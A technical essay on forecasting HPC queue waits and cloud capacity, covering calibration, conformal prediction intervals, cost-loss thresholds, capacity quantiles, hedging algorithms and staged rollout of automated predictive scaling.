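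For a 90% interval that runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, the losses at the two ends add up to a twentieth of the interval's width, plus the full distance by which the outcome missed the interval, if it did. An interval from 10 to 70 minutes has a loss of 3 minutes when the wait falls inside it and 33 minutes when the job waits 100 minutes. If one job in ten waits that long and the rest fall inside, the average loss is 6 minutes. An interval from zero to 400 minutes contains every wait in this example, but its loss is always 20 minutes.

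### Which jobs should count most

An average over jobs gives a five-minute test run as much weight as a simulation that fills half the machine. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, the learned model estimated runtimes better than users did when every job counted equally. When they weighted each job by the node time it used, users did better than the model on all three machines. On one of them, Eagle, the model led users 0.51 to 0.27 with equal weighting, but users led 0.65 to 0.53 with weighting by node time.

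The reversal also held on most individual days. The model scored higher on 67% to 87% of days when jobs were weighted equally, and users scored higher on 69% to 81% of days when jobs were weighted by node time. An operator who only needs to tell users when typical jobs will finish can use the equally weighted score. The score weighted by node time is a better guide for planning reservations or maintenance, because a few large jobs hold most of the nodes.

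Xiao and colleagues counted how often jobs ran longer than users' estimates and a model's estimates, neither of which had a stated probability. This count is a coverage check for an upper bound. Jobs exceeded users' estimates 11% to 17% of the time and the model's 40% to 54% of the time. Being exceeded about half the time is correct for an estimate of the median runtime, but a fault if an operator treats the estimate as a limit. Operators therefore need to know which quantile a tool is supposed to forecast before they check its coverage.

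### Setting intervals from past errors

When coverage is wrong, conformal prediction can correct it. The method uses a model's past errors to turn its forecasts into intervals, without assuming that the errors follow a normal or any other particular distribution. *A Conformal Prediction-Based Chance-Constrained Programming Approach* (2025) applies the method to data-center scheduling. It uses split conformal prediction, which needs no retraining for each new forecast, because the full version is slow to compute.

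To get 90% intervals for waits, an operator would proceed as follows:

1. Train the model on some of the past jobs and hold out 99 others.
2. Forecast the wait of each held-out job and record the absolute error, meaning the difference between forecast and actual wait regardless of sign.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 40 minutes.
4. Give each new job an interval of 40 minutes either side of its forecast. A forecast of 70 minutes becomes an interval from 30 to 110 minutes.

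The 90th smallest of the 99 held-out errors is the right choice because the new job's error brings the total to 100. If the new job is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99. In general, with *n* held-out errors and an allowed miss rate α, the operator takes the error with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 90% interval needs at least nine held-out errors and a 99% interval at least 99, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of errors available.

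The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over new jobs and over possible sets of held-out errors. With 99 independent held-out errors, the long-run coverage from any one set is typically within about 3 points of 90%, so one operator may get 87% and another 93% from the same procedure. More held-out errors reduce this variation.

The average also hides differences between groups. If three-quarters of jobs are small and a quarter large, the same 40 minutes either side of the forecast might cover 98% of small jobs and 66% of large ones. Overall coverage would be 90%, so the guarantee would hold, but a research group that submits only large jobs would see about a third of its intervals miss. If each group has enough jobs, an operator can restore the guarantee within each one by collecting held-out errors separately.

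Giving every job an interval of the same width is part of the reason coverage can vary between groups of jobs. *A Conformal Prediction-Based Chance-Constrained Programming Approach* recommends methods whose width can vary. One of them, conformalized quantile regression, starts with a model that forecasts a lower and an upper quantile for each job, then moves both ends by an amount calculated from held-out errors. Jobs with unpredictable waits get wider intervals even before this adjustment. The method usually improves coverage within groups but doesn't guarantee it.

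All these guarantees rest on exchangeability, which means that putting the jobs in a different order would not change the probabilities. In *Interference-Aware Edge Runtime Prediction with Conformal Matrix Completion*, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) predict upper bounds on the runtimes of programs on 24 devices. They explicitly assume that the order of the programs makes no difference, that the devices stay the same over time, and that someone can detect when a program's behavior changes and treat it as a new program. These assumptions are reasonable for benchmarks that researchers run themselves. In a queue, however, each wait depends on the jobs before it, and a paper deadline or a new research group can change the workload within days. If the 99 errors come from a quiet month, the intervals will be too narrow in a busy one.

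A common response is to use only recent errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Resource Orchestration for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) does this to forecast the computing power, bandwidth and time needed for each task by AI systems that work in several steps. Its method keeps a window of the most recently completed tasks and assumes that the mix of tasks stays roughly the same within it. A short window adapts quickly but contains few errors. The guarantee formally holds for a window of any size, but a 90% upper bound is infinite if the window has fewer than nine tasks.

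This method calculates each error by subtracting the window's average from a past value. Adding the average back to the chosen error gives one of the past values, so the bound closely resembles the one Brevik and colleagues calculate from past waits. If applied to a queue, it would have the same weakness during a sudden backlog.

### How rarely researchers check

Most published wait-time forecasts have no stated probability to check. *Quantifying Uncertainty in HPC Job Queue Time Predictions*, a three-page paper from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, found that only one of 14 studies on predicting waits had examined uncertainty. Its method adds a lower and an upper bound to a regression model's single-number forecast, at a confidence level the operator can choose. The researchers expect the method to work for other quantities too. Operators could check the bounds by counting how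 often actual values fall between them, whatever the underlying model.

Studies also measure accuracy in such different ways that their results are hard to compare, as Duplyakin pointed out the same year in *How well can we predict two most important metrics for HPC jobs*. The most recent paper on that talk's list of earlier work, *A machine learning approach for an HPC use case* (Vercellino, Scionti and colleagues, 2023), does examine uncertainty. The researchers ran a neural network 200 times for each job, switching off a different random part of it each time. The more the 200 answers varied, the less certain the forecast. On days with more variation, the network was worse at sorting jobs into four ranges of waiting time. When it forecast the wait in minutes, more variation usually went with larger errors in two of the queues, but not in the one open to everybody.

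The variation among a network's answers for the same job shows which forecasts to doubt, but it isn't a probability. To get intervals with a stated probability, an operator could divide each held-out error by the standard deviation of that job's answers and apply split conformal prediction to the results. Jobs whose answers vary more would then get wider intervals.

In 2022, Brown and colleagues made a hundred forecasts for each job, and these need a similar check. The range from the fifth lowest to the fifth highest would probably be too narrow for an operator to use as a 90% interval, because each forecast is already an average of the waits of similar past jobs, and averages vary less than single waits do. The range reflects uncertainty about how long other jobs will run but leaves out most of the differences in wait between similar jobs.

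Brown and colleagues instead reported the share of forecasts that were off by no more than a fixed number of minutes. With the hundred draws and a single model, 54% were within five minutes on ARCHER2 and 70% on Cirrus, but only 27% on a four-cabinet ARCHER2 system. *Predictive Modeling of HPC Job Queue Times* (2025) reported 94.2% reliability within ten minutes. That rate covers all jobs together, and an individual job's chance of an accurate forecast may be very different. For example, if 85% of jobs started immediately and the model got all of them right, it would have been right for only about 61% of the rest.

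### Intervals for right-sizing virtual machines

Intervals are also uncommon in workload forecasting. Majd, Cheng and Pahlevan (2025), in *Right-sizing Recommendations (RSR)*, report that 93.7% of the studies in a recent survey of cloud workload prediction forecast a single value, and 6.3% used conformal prediction. They forecast processor use to help decide whether to move a program to a smaller virtual machine. After the move, they want processor use to stay at or below 70% of capacity 99% of the time, and memory use to peak below 60%. They use the upper end of a prediction interval as their upper bound because they consider a simpler bound, the highest use on record, too cautious for many programs.

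Majd and colleagues tested seven models on public records from Microsoft's Azure cloud for 2017 and 2019, choosing from virtual machines that had run for at least 29 days. To build an interval, they repeatedly drew random errors from the model's past ones and added them to its forecasts. The interval is the middle share of the results. They call this conformal prediction, but it differs from the split method described above, and the ranking argument doesn't apply to it. It relies on future errors resembling past ones and being uncorrelated, which an operator would have to check.

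XGBoost and CatBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, ranked highest for coverage, while plain linear regression ranked highest for forecast accuracy. But Majd and colleagues report the coverage results as rankings, which don't show whether even the top model reached its stated level. If higher coverage always ranks higher, a model can also rank higher by making its intervals too wide.

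They also averaged the processor load over each five-minute period, smoothed it, and clipped unusual spikes. This helps a model learn the regular pattern, but programs slow down during the spikes. An operator should therefore check how often the forecast interval contains the raw measurements, preferably the maximum from each period, before using it to reduce a machine's capacity.

### How the choice of test data flatters a model

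Coverage and accuracy both depend on which jobs the tester holds out. Vercellino and colleagues showed how large the effect can be, using 37,859 jobs that ran on one cluster over 34 days. In one test, they held out a random tenth of the jobs. In another, they trained the models on jobs that finished before the last day and tested them on jobs submitted after that.

A model that averages the waits of the most similar past jobs had a mean error of 20.7 minutes when tested on random jobs and 242.2 minutes when tested on the last day's jobs. The mean errors of two neural networks rose from about 40 minutes to between 214 and 225 minutes. All three models' errors on the last day's jobs were larger than the average wait over the whole period, which was 156 minutes. When the models sorted jobs into four ranges of waiting time, the similar-jobs model's F1 score, a measure of correct sorting that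 runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.04.

A random split can put jobs submitted minutes before or after a test job into the training data, so the model can copy their outcomes instead of forecasting. Vercellino and colleagues conclude that results from such a split are not predictions in the strict sense.

The same leak would make conformal intervals far too narrow. Held-out errors from a random split average about 20 minutes here, and the intervals would be applied to jobs whose errors average 242 minutes. The held-out jobs have to come after the training jobs, as the new jobs will.

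Part of the difference has other causes. The records began and ended around maintenance periods, and jobs in the queue open to everybody often failed, which made their runtimes hard to predict. Some patterns also seem to have been temporary. When the researchers removed most of the details about the state of the cluster, sorting of the last day's jobs improved. The similar-jobs model's F1 score rose from 0.04 to 0.29 on those jobs but stayed at 0.92 on random test jobs, so a random test would have given an operator no reason to remove the details.

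Testing on a single later day can also make a model look more accurate than it is. On records from a cluster in Karlsruhe, Germany, the similar-jobs model had a mean error of 42.8 minutes on the last day and 76.2 minutes on random jobs. The last day had only 439 test jobs and was probably easier to predict, since 90% of those jobs fell into the shortest range of waits, compared with 77% of the random ones.

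Testing on many successive days avoids both problems. Xiao and colleagues trained their model on the previous 100 days, tested it on the next day, then moved forward one day and repeated this for about 1,400 days on each machine. An operator can measure coverage the same way, and will also see whether it drops after holidays, maintenance or the arrival of new users.

When Zhou and colleagues forecast wait times at the University of South Carolina, their R-squared fell from about 0.87 to 0.33 without the submission time. They do not state whether they chose the test jobs at random or by date, which readers need to know to interpret the result.

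A random split seems more likely to me. The model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and each tree splits jobs into those before and after certain dates. The model measures submission time from January 1 of each year, and the reported scores are averages across the years 2018 to 2023. If each year had its own model and the test jobs came from the last months of that year, every test date would fall after the trees' final dividing date. Submission time would then do almost nothing to help the trees distinguish one test job from another. A large gain is much easier to explain if the trees were trained on other jobs from the same hours.

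If the split was random, the R-squared of 0.87 mostly measures how well the model fills gaps in past data. Even 0.33 may be too high for future jobs, because that version used the submitter's identity and could have matched jobs from the same burst. Neither figure measures how often a wait will fall within a stated range, since R-squared measures the fit of single-number forecasts. The model runs whenever someone submits a job, so the university could save each forecast and compare it with the start time that Slurm records. A few months of these comparisons would show how accurate the model is on jobs outside its training data and provide the held-out errors needed to calculate an interval.

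## Setting the threshold for acting on a forecast

Even with a well-calibrated forecast, an operator has to decide how likely a bad event must be before it is worth acting to prevent it. This threshold depends on the downsides of acting and the losses it would prevent, and the rules for setting it are arithmetic. The evidence on how those rules perform comes from weather forecasting, simulations and records of cloud failures, not from observing operators choose thresholds.

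### The cost-loss rule

Suppose the administrator with the Thursday deadline can rent cloud machines tonight for $300, and a missed deadline would cost the research group $1,500. Renting costs $300 whatever happens. Waiting costs $1,500 with probability *p*, or 1,500*p* on average. Renting is cheaper when

*p* > 300 / 1,500 = 0.2.

In general, an operator should act when the probability of the bad event exceeds *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the average loss that acting avoids. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, traces this cost-loss model to work from 1952 and 1977. If the rented machines would prevent a missed deadline only two times in three, acting avoids $1,000 on average and the threshold rises to 0.3.

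The rule assumes that the stated probability is accurate. If the forecast is 0.15, the administrator waits. But if events with that forecast happen 25% of the time, waiting costs $375 on average, $75 more than renting. An administrator who has found this error in the logs should compare 0.25 with the threshold instead. An error doesn't affect this decision if the stated and actual probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. For example, the administrator would rent at either 0.5 or 0.7.

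*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) tries a range of thresholds and finds which works best for each ratio of cost to loss, so it doesn't rely on perfect calibration. An operator can do the same with logged forecasts. The threshold that did best on past forecasts will look better than it is, so the operator should choose it on one period and test it on a later one.

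Many wait-time tools give quantiles instead of probabilities. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) shows that the same rule applies to them: someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 should act when the 0.9 quantile crosses the critical value. For the administrator, whose ratio is 0.2, renting is worthwhile when the 0.8 quantile of the wait is longer than the job can wait. Acting on a 0.95 upper bound would mean renting once the probability of too long a wait reaches 0.05, which is too cautious for these costs.

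### How much capacity to hold

Suppose each node-hour of shortage costs $18 and each idle node-hour costs $2. An operator who holds *q* nodes can work out whether to add one more. The extra node saves $18 if demand exceeds *q* and wastes $2 otherwise, so it is worth adding as long as

18 × P(demand > *q*) > 2 × P(demand ≤ *q*).

The two sides are equal when P(demand ≤ *q*) = 18 / (18 + 2) = 0.9. The operator should therefore hold the 0.9 quantile of forecast demand. In general, the right quantile is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and idle costs.

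This is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many will sell. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) suggests using it to decide how many servers or partitions to allocate to a workflow.

Flunkert, Rebjock and colleagues (2020) report in *A simple and effective predictive resource scaling heuristic for large-scale cloud applications* that extra servers at Amazon typically take a few minutes to half an hour to arrive, and that the provider can start only a limited number at a time. Their method takes the chosen quantile of the forecast for each future moment, begins adding servers early enough to reach it despite the limit, and makes every request earlier by the average delay. In simulations, it did about as well as a full optimization when shortages were penalized much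 more heavily than idle servers. Amazon used similar methods for more than 40,000 internal groups of servers.

The limit on new capacity can also prevent the operator from reaching the target. *Dynamic Cloud Service-Capacity Deployment with Costly Response Readiness* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the operator should then add as much capacity as the limit allows, and should add none if capacity is already above the target.

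### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a shortage occurs on 2% of days. A tool gives an alert before 90% of shortages, but also on 5% of the days without one. Over 1,000 days, the expected counts are:

| | Shortage | No shortage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or 27%, are correct. The tool gives a false alert on a small share of quiet days, but there are 49 quiet days for every day with a shortage.

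Alerts can be worth acting on even when most of them are false. With the administrator's costs, the threshold is 20%, and 27% of the alerts are correct. Acting on all 67 alerts at $300 each, and still missing two shortages at $1,500 each, costs $23,100, compared with $30,000 for never acting.

If shortages occurred on only 1% of days, the same tool would be harmful. About 15% of its alerts would be correct, and acting on all of them would cost $19,050, compared with $15,000 for never acting. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general condition. Alerts lower the average cost only if

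*H*/*F* > [*C* / (*L* − *C*)] × [(1 − *s*) / *s*],

where *H* is the share of events detected, *F* is the share of quiet days with an alert, and *s* is the share of days with an event. Here *H*/*F* is 18. It needs to exceed 12.25 when shortages occur on 2% of days and 24.75 when they occur on 1%.

Published precision, the share of alerts that are correct, can therefore mislead an operator whose cluster has a lower proportion of failures than the test data. *Towards Operator-less Data Centers Through Data-Driven, Predictive, Proactive Autonomics* (2016) predicted node failures in a Google cluster. In the worst case, its models detected 27% of failures with 50% precision at a false alarm rate of 5%. Those three figures imply that failures made up about 16% of the test cases. If failures made up 2%, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of only about 10%.

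Acting on a false alert can cause the harm that the operator wants to prevent. A cloud provider that expects a server's memory to fail can move the server's virtual machines elsewhere, usually while they keep running. Some of these moves fail, and the provider then has to shut the virtual machine down to move it. *Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures* (2024) shows that acting on alerts causes more interruptions than it prevents if precision is below the share of moves that need a shutdown. This is the cost-loss rule with both cost and loss measured in interruptions. For example, if 10% of moves need a shutdown and precision is 8%, acting on 100 alerts causes ten interruptions and prevents eight.

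### What an operator can change

Raising the threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more real events. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* illustrates this trade-off with a service that must answer 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. Its alerts respond to errors that have already happened, but the same trade-off applies to forecasts. An alert that sounds whenever errors reach 0.1% over ten minutes could sound 144 times a day while the service still met its target. If the errors must persist for an hour, brief spikes cause no alerts, but a complete outage would use up 140% of the month's allowed errors before the alert sounded.

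*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) uses a less strict persistence rule to predict failures of graphics processors (GPUs). The method issues a warning when a set number of the latest scores exceed the threshold, so one low score doesn't restart the count. It then suppresses repeat warnings for a while. The settings differ by type of fault, and the tests evaluate the warnings an engineer would receive as well as the model's raw scores.

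A threshold can also be a length of time. When a node in Microsoft's Azure cloud stops responding, the control software can intervene, for example by restarting it, or wait for it to recover. Both cause downtime. *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine* (2018) estimated that replacing a fixed ten-minute wait with the best one would reduce total downtime by 10%.

The forecast horizon matters because the administrator may be able to act later. At a probability of 0.3, the administrator should rent tonight if there will be no later chance, since renting costs $300 and waiting costs $450 on average. But if the administrator will know by morning whether the queue will clear, and can still rent then for $400, waiting costs only 0.3 × $400 = $120 on average. This saving depends on the later response still arriving in time.

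The operator can also start with a less disruptive response, which is worth taking at a lower probability if it avoids the same loss. *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?* (2024) lists several responses to a predicted node failure in the cloud. The provider can make the node less likely to receive new virtual machines, stop sending it any, or move the existing ones away. Google similarly distinguishes between paging an engineer about a fast-growing problem and filing a ticket for the next working day about a slow one.

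Some checks use so little compute that they are worth running every time. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a check that takes 2.71 seconds before a training run on 16 GPUs and helps prevent failures that waste about 130 GPU-hours. Even if the check occupied all 16 GPUs, it would save at least as much GPU time as it used if it prevented one such failure in about 10,000 runs.

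An operator can respond to a predicted fault on a supercomputer by saving the job's state in an extra checkpoint. If the last checkpoint was *t* minutes ago and the prediction is correct with probability *p*, ignoring it loses *pt* minutes of work on average. Saving takes *c* minutes, so the extra checkpoint is worthwhile when *t* > *c*/*p*. If a save takes ten minutes and half of predictions are correct, it is better to ignore predictions in the first 20 minutes after a checkpoint and act on later ones. Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2013), in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction*, prove that the best policy has this form, with a single switch from ignoring predictions to trusting them. They also point out that a prediction is useless if it arrives too late for the save to finish.

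### When caution is prudent and when it is wasteful

Operators often act at lower probabilities, or hold more capacity, than a calculation of average costs suggests. One good reason is that some losses are hard to reverse. Sandholm and Lee (2015), in *Notes on Cloud computing principles*, argue that cloud providers prefer too much capacity to too little because customers they turn away may never return. Such caution is consistent with the cost-loss rule if *L* includes the later losses. If a missed deadline also carries a one-in-five chance of losing a $5,000 grant, *L* is $2,500 and the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.12.

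A second reason is doubt about the costs. Flunkert and colleagues note that the cost of poor performance is harder to measure than the cost of hardware. Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 nodes and a standard deviation of 10, and that each missing node really costs $18 an hour and each idle node $2. The best choice is then about 113 nodes, and shortages and idle nodes together cost an average of $35.10 an hour. A planner who put the shortage cost at $36 would hold about 116 nodes and pay 5% more than necessary. One who put it at $9 would hold about 109 and pay 8% more. Overestimating the shortage cost is slightly cheaper here than underestimating it, but neither mistake is serious.

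Holding 130 nodes would raise the average cost by about 70%, and would be the best choice only if a missing node-hour cost about $1,480. Operators can test any cautious policy this way, by calculating how much a shortage would have to cost to justify it. If nobody can explain why a shortage would cost that much, the extra capacity is probably waste.

Operators may also want to avoid an unusually bad month, even if that raises their average loss. In Stephenson's example, an event occurs on one day in 30 and the cost-loss ratio is 0.1. The average loss is lowest with false alarms on 8% of quiet days, but a high quantile of the monthly loss is lowest at 23%. By Stephenson's formula, the more cautious setting detects about 75% of events instead of 47%, but it raises the average monthly loss from about 0.81 to 0.99 times the loss from one unprotected event. Never acting would give an average of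 1.00, so the cautious setting removes nearly all of the forecast's average benefit. It may still be sensible for a small research group that can't absorb a large loss, but a large provider can spread its losses over many services.

Blame is harder to judge. An on-call engineer may answer for every outage but never see the bill for idle machines. Personal stakes affect thresholds. When Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020) asked people at a public event about weather decisions, they would generally leave a campsite at a lower forecast probability than they would need to go to the beach. Avoiding blame benefits the engineer but not the organization. If outages do no more damage than the calculation assumes, lowering the threshold to avoid blame wastes the organization's money. Managers can reduce the problem by agreeing on the threshold beforehand and judging engineers by whether they followed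 it.

Caution also becomes wasteful when it is added more than once. A user may pad a request, a forecasting tool may output an upper bound, and a planner may then add 20%. Margins that ignore current conditions also cause waste. In simulations of data-center scheduling with uncertain renewable power, *A Conformal Prediction-Based Chance-Constrained Programming Approach* cut costs by up to about 7% by varying the margin with conditions such as the weather and season.

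Simple cautious rules can still do well where demand has no regular pattern. Flunkert and colleagues simulated six hours of demand for 1,000 groups of servers at Amazon. Keeping enough capacity for the highest demand of the past day or week had a lower median cost than their forecast-based method, but cost more in the worst cases.

### Algorithms that hedge against a bad forecast

An operator who doesn't know how far to trust a forecast can combine it with a safe rule that ignores forecasts and has a known worst case. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey such methods in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*. They judge each method by the ratio of its cost to the lowest cost possible in hindsight. Consistency is the highest this ratio can be when the forecast is exactly right, and robustness is the highest it can be for any forecast.

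Suppose a service owner can rent a machine for $1 a day or buy it for $100, without knowing how long the service will run. The safe rule is to rent until the rent totals about $100 and then buy, which never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. A rule that hedges against a wrong forecast might buy on day 50 if the forecast is for at least 100 days of use, and on day 200 otherwise. It costs at most 1.5 times the best choice if the forecast is right and three times if it is wrong. Buying earlier on a long forecast and later on a short one lowers the maximum cost when the forecast is right but raises it when the forecast is wrong.

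*Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) uses each forecast's stated probability to decide how far to trust it. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the method follows the safe rule unless the probability of needing the machine for more than 100 days exceeds 0.8. At a probability of 0.9, it buys the machine after 33 days. If stated probabilities can be off by up to 0.1, it waits 45 days for that same forecast, and if they can be off by a third or more, it always follows the safe rule.

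In capacity decisions too, hedging against bad forecasts means giving up some of the savings from accurate ones. Rutten and Mukherjee (2022), in *Online Capacity Scaling Augmented With Unreliable Machine Learning Predictions*, study when to turn servers on and off. They prove that any method guaranteed to stay within 1% of the lowest possible cost when forecasts are accurate can cost at least 25 times that minimum when forecasts are wrong.

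UQ-Advice, which Johnson, Lechowicz and Hajiesmaili (2025), in *Signal-Aware Workload Shifting Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictors*, introduced, sets the balance from the forecast's own intervals. It schedules work that can run at any time before a deadline while electricity prices or carbon emissions change from hour to hour. Its inputs include a single-number forecast for each hour, a lower and an upper bound, and the lowest and highest prices possible. It works as follows:

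1. Find the best schedule if the single-number forecasts are right.
2. Among all prices within the bounds, find those whose best schedule differs most from the first one. The difference is a score from 0 (same schedule) to 2 (no overlap).
3. Give the forecast's schedule a weight of 1 minus half the score, and the safe rule the rest.
4. Each hour, run the weighted average of the amounts that the two would run.

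Suppose the forecast price is $100 for the first hour and $200 for the second. If the bounds are $90 to $110 and $180 to $220, the first hour is always cheaper, so the score is 0 and the method follows the forecast. If both hours could cost anything from $50 to $250, either could be cheaper. Ignoring any cost of switching, the score is then 2, and the method follows the safe rule. Wide intervals therefore reduce trust in the forecast only when they could change the decision.

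Johnson and colleagues prove three guarantees. If prices range from $100 to $400 and switching costs nothing, their formulas give these limits on the ratio to the lowest possible cost:

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-number forecasts exactly right | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| All prices within their intervals | 1.00 | 2.11 | 1.72 |
| Intervals wrong too | 4.00 | 2.86 | 1.72 |

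The safe rule alone guarantees 1.72. At a score of 1, UQ-Advice has a weaker guarantee of 2.11, and it holds only if every price falls within its interval. An operator who cares most about the worst case may therefore prefer the safe rule. With eight independent hours and 95% coverage in each, all eight prices fall within their intervals only 66% of the time. Narrow but wrong intervals are the most dangerous, because the method then relies fully on a bad forecast.

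Average results were better in simulations by Johnson and colleagues, which used New York electricity prices, carbon data from California, Texas and New England, and real forecasts with intervals.

| Method | Average ratio to lowest possible cost | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| UQ-Advice | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Equal mix of forecast and safe rule | 1.19 | 1.70 |
| Safe rule alone | 1.36 | 2.44 |
| Fixed mix tuned in hindsight | 1.02 | 1.19 |

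The fixed mix in the last row had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose its weights using the same cases they tested it on. When they made the forecasts much less certain without retuning the mix, UQ-Advice did better than the mix by 1.3% on average. UQ-Advice's gain over an equal mix was about 25% for electricity prices but under 2% for carbon emissions. Both kinds of data describe the power supply, so an operator applying the method to queue waits would first need to test it by replaying the cluster's own logs.

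## Moving from forecast-only running to automatic action

Once operators know when a forecast is worth acting on, they have to decide whether a person or the tool should act. Amazon and Google, which have published the most about automating this step, introduce the automation in stages. The evidence comes from product documentation and companies' accounts of their own systems, which tend to describe projects that worked. None of these sources compares introducing automation gradually with introducing it all at once.

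### Five stages of authority

Together, the two companies' practices suggest five stages. Each ends with a gate, a condition the forecast must meet before the tool gets more authority.

| Stage | Evidence that justifies the next stage | Who decides | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on old data | Forecasts hold up on data from after the training period | The team that maintains the tool | Nothing to undo |
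| Forecast-only mode | Live forecasts hold up for weeks, and someone has explained the worst misses | The operator who would act on the forecasts | Return to replay |
| Recommendation with approval | Outcomes show that the recommended actions were right, including those the operator rejected | The owner of each affected service | Stop showing recommendations |
| Automatic action within limits | Services under the tool do better than similar ones without it | Service owners and the head of operations | Switch to approval and restore the old settings |
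| Automatic action by default | Monitoring continues, with no further stage | Management, with an opt-out for owners | Opt out one service, or stop the tool everywhere |

Unlike a replay, forecast-only mode makes the tool cope with late or missing measurements and tests it on outcomes that nobody could have used to tune it.

The rarer harmful actions must be, the more cases an operator needs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 independent cases without a harmful action, by the same calculation that gave 59 past waits for a 5% miss rate. Hourly forecasts provide 299 cases in less than two weeks, but neighboring hours are so alike that they count as far fewer independent cases.

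Approval works best for decisions that are few and expensive, such as renting cloud machines for a deadline, and becomes impractical when a tool makes many small changes. In 2020, Google's right-sizing tool changed a job's limits at least once on about 30% of the days the job ran. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 jobs would have about 3,000 to review every day, which would take 50 hours at one minute per job.

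Limits matter most when a tool can take capacity away. In December 2020, people around the world couldn't log in to Gmail and other Google services for about an hour. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) reports that an automated storage quota system had cut the capacity of Google's central identity system. Google traced the cut to a "zero" error. A rule that no single step may remove more than, say, a tenth of a service's capacity would give engineers time to notice such a mistake.

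Turning the tool off does not undo the changes it has made. To go back, operators need a record of each setting as it was before the tool changed it.

### Amazon's predictive scaling

The Amazon Web Services guide *How predictive scaling works* describes a tool that forecasts how many virtual machines a service will need. The tool requires at least 24 hours of records and uses up to 14 days of them. It produces an hourly forecast for the next 48 hours and updates it every six hours. The operator creates a policy that specifies what to forecast and how busy the machines should be. The policy starts in forecast-only mode.

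Replay takes no waiting. AWS (2022) announced that customers could compare past forecasts with actual use immediately after creating a policy.

The tool also recommends whether to let the policy act automatically. It uses how busy the machines were in each past hour to estimate how many were needed. If ten machines ran at 30% of their processor capacity and the target was 60%, five would have been enough. AWS's *Evaluate your predictive scaling policies* notes that this estimate assumes work is spread evenly across the machines, which isn't the case in real services.

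Ankur Sethi and Kinnar Sen of AWS explain how the comparison leads to a recommendation. According to Sethi and Sen, in *Adopt Recommendations and Monitor Predictive Scaling for Optimal Compute Capacity*, there are three possible results:

- If availability improves or stays the same, and cost falls or stays the same, AWS recommends switching the policy on.
- If availability falls, AWS recommends disabling it.
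- If availability improves but cost rises, the customer decides.

The third result requires the customer's own estimates of what shortages and idle machines cost. "Availability" here means how long the machines were busier than the target. A service can exceed a 60% target for hours without failing any requests, so an operator should also check response times.

By default, the advice covers the past two weeks, and the operator can choose any period from two days to eight weeks. Two weeks is a short time for catching rare failures. If a policy would leave the service short of capacity on one day in 20, and days are independent, the chance of seeing no shortage is 49% over two weeks and 6% over eight. AWS cautions that more data may not help if the load has changed, for example after a period of exceptional demand.

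An operator who switches the policy to "forecast and scale" lets it add machines but never remove them. Removal requires a separate policy that reacts to current use. The larger of the two policies' numbers applies, so a forecast of eight machines has no effect while the number based on current use is ten.

Sethi and Sen write that this design eliminates the risk that an inexact forecast will leave a service with too little capacity, but that is true only if the operator leaves the other settings alone. They add that customers may have to lower the minimum capacity and run their machines closer to full to get the cost savings. A service with these settings depends on the forecast being high enough, at least until the reactive policy catches up.

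By default, the policy cannot scale the group beyond its maximum capacity, according to AWS's *PredictiveScalingConfiguration*, but operators can let the forecast raise that maximum. With a 10% buffer, a forecast of 50 machines raises the maximum from 40 to 55. It stays at 55 until someone lowers it by hand, so one bad forecast can weaken the limit for months.

Operators sometimes know about events the tool can't predict, such as a marketing campaign. AWS's *Override forecast values using scheduled actions* recommends scheduling one action to raise the minimum capacity during the event and another to restore the old minimum afterwards. Overriding the forecast downward is harder because the operator has to return the policy to forecast-only mode and remove machines by hand.

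Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider, uses the same sequence. Its *View the prediction of a predictive scaling rule*, updated in April 2026, advises customers to start with "Predict Only" and switch to automatic scaling after comparing predictions with actual values. After the switch, however, Alibaba's rule adjusts the group's minimum and maximum itself. An operator used to Amazon's tool might wrongly assume that the maximum is a fixed safety limit.

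### How acting on a forecast changes its record

AWS makes recommendations only for policies in forecast-only mode. It warns that the findings are likely to be biased if the operator switches a policy back to forecast-only mode after it has been scaling the group, because the policy helped determine the actual capacity it is compared with.

Suppose a service needs eight machines at nine o'clock and would have only five without the policy. In forecast-only mode, the records show a shortage of three machines that the policy would have prevented. Once the policy is acting, the records show eight machines running at nine and no shortage, so the policy seems to make no difference. The records also stop showing its waste. If it launches twelve machines where the reactive policy would have run eight, the records show only the actual capacity of twelve, and the policy appears to add no cost.

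Acting on a forecast can hide whether it was right. An engineer who rents machines after each of ten shortage alerts may see no shortages. All ten alerts then look like false alarms in the log, even if eight were right. To tell which were right, the engineer has to check whether the load each time would have exceeded the capacity available before renting.

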